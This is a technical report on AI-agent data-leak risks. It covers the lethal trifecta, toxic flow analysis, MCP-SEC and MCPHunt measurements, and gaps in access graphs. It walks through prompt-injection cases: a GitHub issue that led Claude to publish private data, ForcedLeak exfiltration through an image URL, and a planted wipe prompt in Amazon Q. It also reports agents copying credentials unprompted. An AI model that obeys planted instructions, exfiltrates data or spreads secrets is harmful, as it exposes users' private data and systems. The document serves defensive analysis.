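An agent can leak private data to an attacker only if it can reach the data, reads untrusted text that can steer it, and has a channel for sending data out. Security researchers call this combination the lethal trifecta. An agent that can read private documents and send email meets the first and third conditions, but something must still make it send the documents to the wrong person, usually text that an attacker has planted where the agent will read it.

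An access graph covers only the private data an agent can reach. Suppose the invoice agent can query the personnel database and also reads the text of suppliers' invoices. A supplier could hide instructions in an invoice, and the agent might obey them and fetch everyone's salary. If the agent's only output goes to Clara, the supplier gets nothing, although Clara may see salaries she shouldn't. If the company then adds a tool that emails suppliers, the agent can reach the same two databases as before but can now leak both.

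### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how a single server can provide everything needed to leak data. The researchers set up a GitHub account with a public repository containing a simple game and several private repositories. They connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to the account through GitHub's official MCP server.

Anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers, acting as the attacker, opened one that contained instructions for an AI agent. Then, as the account's owner, they asked Claude to look at the open issues. Claude read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. The pull request revealed the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South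 America.

| What the leak needed | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| untrusted text | issues that strangers can open on the public repository |
| private data | the owner's private repositories |
| a channel out | pull requests that anyone can read |

One server and one GitHub account supplied all three. Every tool worked as intended, and GitHub accepted each request because the account had permission to make it. Invariant Labs therefore describes the problem as one of the whole agent system, not a flaw in the server's code, so GitHub can't fix it alone by patching the server.

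An access graph would correctly show a path from Claude Desktop through the server and its credential to the private repositories. A reviewer might well approve that path, since developers often want an agent to work on private code. MCPhound might not catch the problem either, because it looks for paths from one server to another.

The researchers suggest limiting the agent to the repositories it needs. If its token covered only the public repository, the planted issue could still steer the agent, but the agent would have no private code to leak. They also suggest limiting each session to one repository, a rule that a monitoring program can enforce while the agent runs. The access graph stays the same because the token still opens every repository, but the rule stops data from moving between them. It also blocks legitimate tasks that involve two repositories, and it doesn't cover other channels,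 such as an email tool.

### Labelling tools by their part in a leak

Invariant Labs found the GitHub problem with an automated scanner, and in July 2025 it published the method as toxic flow analysis. By then the security company Snyk had bought Invariant Labs. According to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), the analysis builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent could use its tools, then finds and scores the toxic flows, which are dangerous sequences of individually harmless tools.

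Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines four kinds of tool:

| Kind of tool | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| untrusted content | returns text that an attacker may have written | fetching a web page |
| private data | gives the agent private information | reading a file on the user's machine |
| public sink | sends information where an attacker can get it | writing to a public repository |
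| destructive | does something irreversible | deleting a file or sending money |

The scanner reports a data leak flow (code TF001) if an agent has access to untrusted content, private data and a public sink. One tool can fill more than one of these roles. For example, a tool that reads email returns both private correspondence and messages from strangers.

A destructive flow, TF002, needs only untrusted content and a destructive tool. Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026) describes such an attack on Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, in July 2025. A hacker added a prompt to its VS Code extension with instructions to wipe local files and delete cloud resources. The attack didn't require any data to leave the machine, so checking only for leaks would have missed it.

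The flow graph requires more information than an access graph. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* explains that the flow graph combines tool lists and agent configurations with the outside systems the tools can reach. The analysis then marks where an untrusted person could influence the instructions, which steps handle sensitive data, and which cross a trust boundary.

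Invariant Labs (2025) argues that a proper analysis must consider every possible combination of tools, because nobody can predict which ones an agent will use. A scanner that uses these labels doesn't have to check each combination, even though 20 tools have more than a million. In an ordinary host, the model reads every tool's output and can call any other tool next, so a data leak flow is possible whenever each of the three labels appears on at least one tool. The scanner can check that by reading the tool list once.

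The labels also keep the report short. Six tools that return untrusted content, five that read private data and four public sinks can form 120 different sequences, but the report needs to list only the 15 tools, grouped by label. MCP Directory's *Snyk Agent Scan* reproduces a version of the scanner's instructions that shows only the top three tools by default. Snyk lists several factors that can raise a flow's score, including the sensitivity of the data, the ease of the attack and the kind of sink, but gives no formula or weights.

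### Where the labels can go wrong

A tool's label may depend on its credential. The GitHub server's tool list could look the same with a token for one public repository as with a token for the owner's whole account, but only the second token gives the agent access to private data. A scanner that has only the tool names and descriptions would report the same leak in both cases. Checking the derivation rule's last condition, that the credential opens the resource, could show which case applies, so an access graph is useful for toxic flow analysis but can't replace that analysis.

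Labels on tools can also miss a channel. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce. The attacker planted instructions in a web form for sales enquiries, and Salesforce stored them as an ordinary customer record. When an employee asked the agent to process the record, the agent leaked data through the address of an image. A scanner that looked only for tools that send messages would have missed that channel. Snyk points out that the agent's reply is another possible sink if the user is untrusted. This applies to the public Copilot Studio agents described earlier, because a stranger can read their answers.

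Nor does every exposure need planted text. AI Engineer (2026) describes agents that made extra copies of customer data while doing legitimate work.

### How the scanner has changed

The first version, MCP-scan, covered only MCP servers that the user had installed, so it would have missed an attack that planted instructions in Jira, a task-tracking system, and used tools built into the code editor Cursor. After this attack became known, Snyk Labs extended the scanner to Cursor's built-in tools. The public sinks in the scanner's sample output include Cursor's terminal.

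By 2026 the program had become Snyk Agent Scan. It looks for the configuration files of 13 agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It also checks skills, which are written instructions an agent loads for particular kinds of task. One warning is for skills that make an agent read untrusted websites, where the agent could pick up an attacker's text even if no MCP server is involved. Companies can run the scanner in the background on employees' machines and collect the results in one place.

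agent-bom promises never to execute MCP servers, but Agent Scan starts local ones to get their current tool lists. This avoids the problem of an outdated registry, at the risk of running a malicious program. The scanner therefore asks for consent before it starts each server, and Snyk recommends using a sandbox for servers from unfamiliar sources.

Agent Scan sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis. Snyk says it doesn't store or log the contents and results of tool calls, so the labels in an ordinary scan presumably come from the descriptions. Toxic flow analysis can in principle also use data from running agents, which would show what the tools return.

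Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) called the technique promising but in its early stages. Neither Invariant Labs nor Snyk gives an error rate for it. Outsiders would have difficulty measuring the error rate because Snyk treats large-scale scanning through its standard service as abuse and blocks the accounts responsible. The best evidence on labels inferred from tool descriptions comes from a separate academic project.

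### MCP-SEC's descriptions and live tests

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) built a system called MCP-SEC to find out how many real tools could take part in a leak. They collected 1,360 servers from two public directories and a GitHub list, including only packages that can be downloaded and started with a single command. MCP-SEC started each server, requested its tool list, and found 12,230 tools in total.

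The rest of the work had two stages:

1. **Reading the descriptions.** GPT-4o read the names, descriptions and input schemas of all the tools on a server together. It decided which tools could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. Three people reviewed its answers and settled disagreements by majority vote.
2. **Running the tools.** For each capability that a tool seemed to have, MCP-SEC gave Cursor a request that named the tool. Where possible, the researchers planted fake secrets and marked text so that they could recognise them in the results. A language model read the logs to decide whether the tool had done what its description suggested, and three reviewers checked its decisions.

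The first stage flagged 5,666 tools, or 46% of the total. The live test confirmed 1,062 of these, which is 8.7% of all tools and just under a fifth of the flagged ones.

| Confirmed capability | Tools | Share of tools | Servers | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brings in outside text | 487 | 4.0% | 128 | 9.4% |
| reads private data | 406 | 3.3% | 155 | 11.4% |
| sends data out | 190 | 1.6% | 96 | 7.1% |
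| at least one of these | 1,062 | 8.7% | 370 | 27.2% |

The rows overlap because some tools and servers have several capabilities. Two tools had all three. One example is a tool that runs any command, since a command can download a page, open a file or send a message.

A server's capabilities depend on its purpose. Of the servers for email and other communication, 37% could send data out. Development and testing servers were the most likely to be able to read private data (29%), and social media servers were the most likely to be able to bring in outside text (28%). A developer who connects one of each, even for good reasons, may give an agent all three capabilities needed for a leak.

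### Why most flagged tools failed the live test

A tool could fail the test even if its description was accurate, so the results don't show that four out of five descriptions were misleading. About 30% of the servers needed an account with an outside service that the researchers couldn't get, for instance because registration required a credit card. Others needed a database or a Kubernetes cluster, and some didn't run reliably even when set up correctly. A mail tool fails the test without a mail account, but it would work for an employee who has one.

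The paper doesn't break down the 4,604 unconfirmed tools by cause. If 30% of the flagged tools belonged to servers that nobody could sign in to, about 3,970 testable tools would remain, of which 27% passed. Missing accounts would then explain only a small part of the gap. The rest could come from missing software, broken servers, wrong descriptions or a test that was too strict. The true share of correct labels could be far higher than 19%, but these results don't show how much higher.

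The project also reports that, in the first stage, reviewers agreed with 85.5% of GPT-4o's positive labels, and that GPT-4o found 98% of those they thought it should have found. The reviewers judged each tool from its description and GPT-4o's summary and reasoning, which may have influenced them. The figures therefore measure agreement about what a description means, not whether the tool works that way, so a scanner's developers shouldn't use 0.855 as the probability that a labelled tool has the capability.

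Some labels look doubtful even after the reviews. The paper's table of the riskiest servers lists one for Hacker News, an online forum, as having nine tools that send data out and none that bring in outside text, but the accompanying discussion describes the same server as a source of tools that bring text in.

Despite these problems, running the tools is worth the effort for a company checking its own agents. MCP-SEC needed 255 hours of computer time and 214 hours of human review for all 12,230 tools, or about 138 seconds per tool. At that rate, 200 tools would take less than eight hours. The company would also have the accounts and databases that the researchers lacked, so it would learn more from a failed test.

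### Ten complete chains

The 1,062 tools passed their tests individually. Together, they could form more than 37 million chains with one tool for each part of a leak. Zhao and colleagues tested ten of these chains from beginning to end, choosing the tools mainly by popularity. Nine chains combined tools from different servers at random, and the tenth used a single Microsoft 365 server that could both read and send mail.

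The researchers ran each of the ten chains ten times in Cursor, with automatic approval of tool calls. The paper emphasises that nine of the chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 individual runs ended in a leak. The most successful chain leaked data in eight of its ten runs, and another did so only once.

The chain that never worked required the model to scrape a web page, read work plans and hide them in the name of a folder in a music collection. The researchers think the model didn't complete it because the three tools had so little to do with each other. That's plausible, but one failed chain is little evidence for it. If they are right, a scanner that treats every combination of labels alike will overstate the risk from unrelated tools.

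A further experiment kept the tools the same and changed the model. The chain consisted of a tool that fetches web pages, one that reads files and one that sends email. The researchers tried three wordings of the planted text in five host applications, with five runs for each available combination. Adding up their results gives:

| Model | Runs | Leaks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 60 | 45 | 75% |
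| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 | 53 | 71% |
| Cursor's automatic choice | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75 | 12 | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75 | 11 | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 75 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75 | 0 | 0% |

An access graph and a list of toxic flows would both be the same in every row. Estimating the probability of a leak from either one requires separately measuring how often the model follows instructions in planted text.

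The host application can also affect whether a model leaks data. GPT-4.1 leaked data in 9 of 15 runs in Codex but in only 3 of 60 in the other four applications. This result doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that each model behaves similarly across applications.

A result of 0 in 75 is encouraging but doesn't prove that a model is safe. Even if the runs were independent, a true leak rate of up to about 4% would be consistent with it. The researchers used fixed wordings, whereas a determined attacker would keep adjusting the text until something worked. Claude 4 Opus had already failed in the GitHub demonstration. The percentages describe particular models from 2025 or earlier, so they shouldn't be applied to current ones.

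Automatic approval made the attacks easier, because a person who checked each call might have stopped the email. Zhao and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users approve everything automatically.

### How often the three conditions occur together

Noma Security, which sells security products for AI agents, analysed hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills for a report published in spring 2026. Help Net Security reports that half of the servers that can communicate externally also take untrusted input and have access to sensitive data in the same toolset. Security Boulevard adds that 76% of the servers in organizations have high-risk capabilities, and that one in four popular servers lets an agent run arbitrary code.

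MCP-SEC's results suggest a much lower figure. Of the 96 servers it confirmed could send data out, only two (2%) also had both of the other capabilities. Much of the difference may come from the choice of servers. Noma looked at popular servers and ones used by organizations, which often connect to business systems with many tools. MCP-SEC's sample included many small projects, and its live test excluded tools that needed an account the researchers didn't have. It is unclear from either article whether Noma ran the tools or relied on their descriptions. Noma's 50% is a vendor's analysis of what servers could do, and MCP-SEC's 2% is best treated as a minimum.

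Both percentages are for individual servers, but an agent can combine tools from all the servers it uses. Four servers picked at random from MCP-SEC's sample would have about a 2% chance of together providing all three confirmed capabilities, and ten would have about a 21% chance. Real users don't choose servers at random, and these figures leave out the agent's built-in tools.

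## What configuration does not show

An access graph that a scanner derives from configuration can include false paths, which the agent can't use, and omit paths that the agent can use. A false path wastes a security team's time and makes developers less willing to act on the next report. A missed path is usually worse, because nobody checks a path that isn't in the graph.

### False paths

AWS has published a demonstration in which sales and finance staff share one agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for agents. The agent can query customer records in a DynamoDB database. A scanner that read only the agent's configuration would show a path from every employee through the agent to the invoices, even though sales staff cannot reach them. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) reports that each request includes the employee's department,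 so the database can refuse another department's records whatever the agent requests.

How reliable such a check is depends on where it runs. The filter for document collections in the same demonstration runs in the application layer, and AWS recommends separate collections with their own permissions for customers who need stricter isolation. An application-layer filter is therefore weaker grounds for a scanner to delete a path than a rule the database enforces.

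An expired credential also makes a path false. Temporary AWS credentials expire after 1 to 12 hours, according to a project page on PyPI, so a key that a scanner finds may no longer work when someone reads the report. But PyPI's *bedrock keys security* warns that API keys for Bedrock, AWS's model service, leave behind user accounts that AWS never cleans up automatically. If such an account also has a long-term access key, that key still works after the Bedrock key expires. A scanner should therefore look for the account's other credentials before dropping the path.

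A sandbox can also block a path that permissions allow. AgentCore's Code Interpreter runs code for an agent in an isolated environment, and a customer can attach an AWS role to it. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reports that an interpreter in sandbox mode could reach S3, AWS's file storage, but not STS, the service that issues temporary credentials. If the attached role is allowed to assume a second role, a graph based on permissions would include the resources the second role can reach, even though code inside the sandbox can't request that role's credentials.

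The sandbox blocks the connection but leaves the permission in place. Sonrai Security noted that the role's credentials are inside the sandbox, so someone who copied them out might be able to use permissions that don't work inside it. BeyondTrust found that even in "Sandbox" mode, an interpreter could still send DNS queries, which normally look up network addresses but can also carry data out. A scanner that ignored every path behind a sandbox setting would have missed that route.

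### Missed paths

A program can change after a scan. The news digest *2026-03-25 AI创业新闻* (2026) reports that on March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of litellm, a popular Python package, containing code that collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. If a tool server installed the newest litellm whenever it started, a scan on March 23 would have described it correctly. A day later, the same configuration entry could have started a program that searched the machine for keys, with no change to the server's tool list.

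A server can also have connections that its customers can't see. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in the MCP server of Asana, a project-management company, that exposed project data from about 1,000 organizations to other customers. Each customer's configuration would have contained an ordinary entry for Asana. The link between customers' data existed only inside Asana's system, so no scan of a customer's laptop could have found it.

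Finally, an agent can find a credential while it works. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) relays an example from HYPR, an identity security company. An engineer was doing design work with an agent that needed details about the AWS environment. The agent used the session the engineer had already opened through AWS's command-line program. HYPR sells a product for this problem, but the example is plausible because a program running under the engineer's account can normally use whatever the engineer has signed in to.

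A scanner could account for that path by drawing an edge from every agent with a shell to every credential its user's programs can read. The edges would be correct, but the graph would then show nearly every coding agent with access to everything its user has, which would give a security team little help in deciding where to start.

### Secrets that move during ordinary work

Li and colleagues measured how often agents copy credentials to new places without being attacked. In their April 2026 experiments, agents had eight trusted MCP servers, for files, Git, a database, long-term memory, web requests, a browser, a shell and the time. The researchers wrote 147 tasks, such as exporting a database or writing a deployment script, and ran them with five models. Each model completed 723 runs, 3,615 in total.

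The labelling didn't require anyone to judge the model's intentions:

1. The researchers planted fake credentials in realistic formats in files, database tables and the agent's memory.
2. A program recorded every tool call and noted which of these strings the agent had read.
3. If a later call wrote one of the strings across a boundary, the program counted the run as propagation. The boundary could be between two servers, two tools or two locations.

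Because a different folder on the same file server counts as another location, the rates don't measure only movement between servers.

The researchers also sorted the tasks before the experiments. Some tasks, such as "copy everything", can't be completed without the secret. Others ask for a summary, report or script that could leave the secret out. Two outsiders later sorted all 147 tasks without seeing the results and agreed with each other on 138 of them.

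| Model | Copied a secret, all tasks | Copied a secret the task didn't require |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3% | 13.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 36.4% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.8% | 36.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.2% | 41.3% |

The middle column covers the 387 runs per model that used the main sets of planted secrets, and the last column covers 288 of those runs. The other runs used a different set of secrets or harmless test values. Li and colleagues report 0% for the harmless values, but they defined it as 0% in advance, so it isn't evidence that the detector raises no false alarms.

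Across all five models, the kind of data flow predicted unnecessary copying of secrets about twice as well as the choice of model did. GPT-5.4 copied a secret in 29 of 39 runs that moved data from a web page in the browser to a local file or database, but in only 1 of 39 that produced a document from files. This is encouraging for static analysis, because a graph that distinguishes reading from writing can represent the kind of flow. In MCP-SEC's tests with planted instructions, however, the result depended heavily on the model.

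The detector finds only exact copies of at least ten characters, so it misses a secret that the agent encodes or paraphrases. The researchers invented the tasks themselves, and each model tried each combination of task and environment only once. The percentages are therefore better for comparing routes than for predicting how often a company's agents will copy a key.

### A migration that creates a new path

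In the paper's opening example, a user asks an agent to move a project from one directory to another. The agent does as asked. It reads configuration files that contain API keys, copies everything to the new directory and reports success.

Here is how that could change an access graph, with invented names. The project is in `/apps/shop`, and its `.env` file contains a key for a payment service. A coding agent can read that directory. A support agent can't, but it can read `/shared`. Before the migration, the graph has one path to the payment service:

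coding agent → file server → `/apps/shop/.env` → payment key → payment service

The developer then asks the coding agent to copy the project to `/shared/shop-v2`, which adds another:

support agent → file server → `/shared/shop-v2/.env` → payment key → payment service

The support agent can now use the key too, if it has a suitable tool. Nobody has edited a configuration file or granted a permission. Every edge in the earlier graph is still correct, but the graph has no node for the new file.

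Better behaviour by the model wouldn't solve this. GPT-5.4 copied secrets in 12 of the 39 file-to-file runs, and in all 12 the task required it. Li and colleagues also added instructions about secrets to the prompts of three models. On one set of tasks, the most detailed version cut GPT-5.4's overall rate from 24.3% to 1.9% and MiniMax-M2.7's from 50.9% to 26.9%. But every model still spread credentials in a task that involved copying a whole project, because leaving them out would have meant disobeying the user.

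A scanner could try to predict such copies by assuming that any secret an agent can read may end up anywhere the agent can write. With a fixed list of folders, this avoids the undecidability that Harrison and colleagues proved for permission systems in general. But the output would be hard to use, because an agent that can read 20 secrets and write to 50 folders would yield 1,000 possible copies, almost none of which will ever exist. Scanning again after a migration is more practical, particularly if the scanner compares key fingerprints so that it can match the payment key in its new location.

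### Credentials inside a code sandbox

In September 2026, BeyondTrust described two flaws in AgentCore's Python software kit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that the function that installs packages in the Code Interpreter didn't check their names strictly enough. A crafted name could make the sandbox run an attacker's commands, which could read the temporary credentials of the interpreter's execution role, the AWS role its code runs under. The attack required an affected version of the kit, a custom interpreter with a role attached and an attacker able to influence the package name. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), a July bulletin that credits BeyondTrust, advises customers to upgrade to version 1.18.1.

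An earlier post, BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, explains why the credentials were there to read. AgentCore delivers them to the isolated machine so that code running there can call AWS services, and any code on that machine can read them. A static graph would therefore have needed this edge:

code in the interpreter → can read → execution role's credentials

An edge from the interpreter to the role's credentials covers their use both inside the interpreter and by an attacker who takes them elsewhere. An acts-as edge from the interpreter to the role would be nearly accurate, but it could suggest that the role's access is available only from inside the interpreter.

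A scanner could have drawn this edge before anyone knew about the flaws, because the interpreter's settings specify whether it has a role. According to BeyondTrust, an interpreter without a role has no credentials to expose. The path also needs an edge from the person who can influence a package name to the code in the interpreter, and a scanner could not have found that edge in any configuration file. Once AWS had published the flaw, a scanner such as agent-bom could in principle add that edge by matching the kit's version number.

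The sandbox's isolation held throughout, so the harm depended on what the role was allowed to do. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* describes a separate finding by Zenity Labs, in which AgentCore's default role had such broad permissions that one agent's stolen credentials gave access to the source code and stored conversations of other agents in the same account.

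A scanner can also infer false paths in AgentCore. One AWS permission lets its holder run commands on the machine that hosts an agent, but BeyondTrust notes that an agent runtime rejects such commands if it is configured to authenticate callers with signed tokens instead of AWS permissions. The scanner has to read both the permission and the runtime's authentication setting.

### Why a caller can't see a remote agent's access

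An agent may also delegate work to an agent at another company. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now governs, is a standard way to do this. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) identifies opaque execution as A2A's central design principle, meaning that the calling agent sends a task and gets a result but can't see the remote agent's reasoning, tool calls or intermediate state. This lets companies collaborate without revealing how their agents work.

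Before sending a task over A2A, the caller reads the remote agent's Agent Card, a file with its identity, address, sign-in requirements and skills. The remote agent's owner writes the skill descriptions, and nothing in the protocol verifies them. A signature on the card can confirm who published it, but not whether the agent has those skills. An MCP server has to list the tools it offers, but an A2A agent doesn't have to reveal its tools, the credentials they use or the other agents it may call.

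Suppose Clara's planning agent asks a supplier's agent to resolve a disputed invoice, and the supplier's agent passes part of the job to a shipping company's agent. Each agent authenticates only to the next, so the shipping agent can tell that the supplier is calling but not that Clara started the job. If the shipping agent then needs a credential for another service, its request goes back along the chain to Clara. The request appears to her to come from her own planner, and the protocol doesn't identify which agent needs the credential. If she supplies one, the supplier's agent could keep a copy and use it later. Clara's company would then have a credential somewhere its graph doesn't include, much as in the file migration.

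Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record of who started a job and which agents passed it on. The record would help Clara decide whether to supply the credential, but it wouldn't list the supplier's tools or databases. Her company's graph would therefore still end at the supplier's agent. They studied the specification, not deployed systems, and two companies can agree to disclose more than the protocol requires.

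In an ordinary search, a remote agent with no outgoing edges looks like a dead end, just as a database does. Marking the node "access beyond this point unknown" would be more accurate and would let a report list the agents whose reach nobody has established.

### Joining the graph to recorded actions

Many of these errors would be easier to find with evidence from running systems:

| Error in the graph | Evidence that could reveal it |
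|---|---|
| a server-side check blocks the call | a refusal in the log, or a test call from an account in another department |
| the credential has expired | a sign-in attempt |
| a sandbox blocks the connection | a test connection from inside the sandbox |
| a program changed after the scan | a new scan, or a record of the files the program opens |
| a server has a hidden connection | the provider's own logs |
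| the agent finds a credential | a record of its shell commands |
| the agent copies a credential | a record of what it writes, or a new scan |

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Agent-BOM, the graph representation mentioned earlier, which holds both kinds of evidence. One layer contains the agent's models, prompts, tools, skills, code, knowledge sources and long-term memory. The other contains what happened during a run, including inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions, actions and outputs. Edges between the layers connect each action to the tool it used, or to the memory it read or changed. Attributes record where something came from and whether anyone authorized it.

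An investigator starts from a suspicious node, traces back to its source and forward to its effects, and then checks the attributes along that path. In the migration example, the investigator could start from the new `.env` file, trace the copy back to the developer's request, and look for later actions that read the file. A plain access graph can show that the coding agent could make the copy, but not that it did so or why.

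The researchers built Agent-BOM into OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and used it to reconstruct four attack scenarios, one of which involved poisoned memory that carried over between sessions. The reconstructions show that Agent-BOM can represent attack chains like these, but four chosen cases don't provide an error rate. The paper also compares Agent-BOM with nine other kinds of record on six questions that the researchers wrote themselves. Agent-BOM gets full marks on all six, and none of the others does on more than two. Its reasoning nodes may also be unreliable as evidence, because the reasons a model writes down may not be the real causes of its actions.

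### Tracking where data came from

Agent-BOM is mainly for investigations after the event. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, check tool calls before they go out. Their program connects to an agent's harness, the software that runs the model and passes on its tool calls, and looks at both who authorized a call and where its data came from. The data check works roughly like this:

1. When the agent reads a file, web page or tool result, AGATE divides the text into 12-character pieces and stores a fingerprint of each with its source.
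2. Before a call leaves, AGATE takes the fields that carry data, such as a shell command or the contents of a message, and looks for matching pieces.
3. If it finds a match, it checks whether the operator's policy allows data from that source to go to that destination.

AGATE accepts authorization from the operator's own rules and genuine approvals from the harness, but not from a claim in a document that the user has already agreed. An approval covers only the exact arguments of one call, and by default it lasts 30 minutes or three uses. A configuration scan could easily miss such temporary access, or report it after it has ended.

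In tests, AGATE's data check blocked some legitimate work. It issued at least one denial in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight denials, five came from legitimate reuse of text, two came from false matches on file names, and one correctly applied the policy. The paper doesn't report how many tasks failed as a result.

The check also missed a harmful call. An agent was cleaning up a mailbox, and a planted note falsely claimed that the user had approved permanent deletion. AGATE blocked one call, but the agent changed the arguments and a later call reached the deletion tool, which was simulated in this test. Any method that compares text, including the labelling in MCPHunt, has this weakness.

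Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt the graph of events from AGATE's stored records, and it matched the graph from the live run in all 63 scenarios on both test platforms. The match is good evidence that the records are consistent, but an event that AGATE never recorded would be absent from both graphs. In the scenarios with a list of expected steps, AGATE recorded 334 of 376 steps on one platform and 328 on the other. Some of the missing steps never happened because a policy blocked them, but others were outside what AGATE could observe.

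A guard that tracks data can still reduce copying. MCPHunt includes a small trial of one that removes planted secrets from write calls. In 39 pairs of runs on browser tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share of runs that copied a secret fell from 79.5% to 51.3%, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed.

### Paths that leave no record

An access graph is supposed to show which paths an agent could use, but logs show only which ones it has used. A successful call is strong evidence that a path existed at that moment, while the absence of calls is much weaker evidence that it didn't. If an agent uses a path about once every 90 days, at random times, a 30-day log has roughly a 72% chance of containing no trace of it. The invoice agent in the earlier example may never have queried the personnel database, but it can still do so if someone plants the right instruction in an invoice.

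A security team can use logs to add or confirm edges, but shouldn't delete an edge just because nobody has used it. A long period without use is a good reason to ask whether the agent needs the permission. To find out whether an unused path works, the team has to test it, as MCP-SEC did with individual tools.

An agent's activity may not be logged. According to BeyondTrust, AWS's audit log records by default when someone creates an AgentCore resource, but not when someone later runs a command in it. Customers can turn on logging for those commands, but the records show the caller, time and target, not the command itself. Other logs can capture the command or code, though customers have to set them up for the Code Interpreter. Even then, an attacker who uses an agent's own credentials can be hard to spot, because the activity may look like the application's normal work.

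A log entry can also name the wrong caller, such as when a server reuses one user's authorization for another. In December 2026, AWS announced a partial remedy called IAM for Agents, which ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) describes as giving every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. That should make it easier to tell agents apart in AWS's records, but not in the records of a database they reach through one shared login.

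A hook on tool calls records less than a service's own log. It can record what the agent sent and what came back, but not everything the service did in between or afterwards. In one OpenClaw deployment, Zhang and colleagues matched all 37 recorded tool calls with the host's own records, but an effect about 25 seconds after a tool had finished left no corresponding event. The gap is much larger with a remote agent. A hook on Clara's planner would record the disputed invoice going out and the supplier's answer coming back, but only the supplier and the shipping company could say which databases their agents opened to produce that answer.
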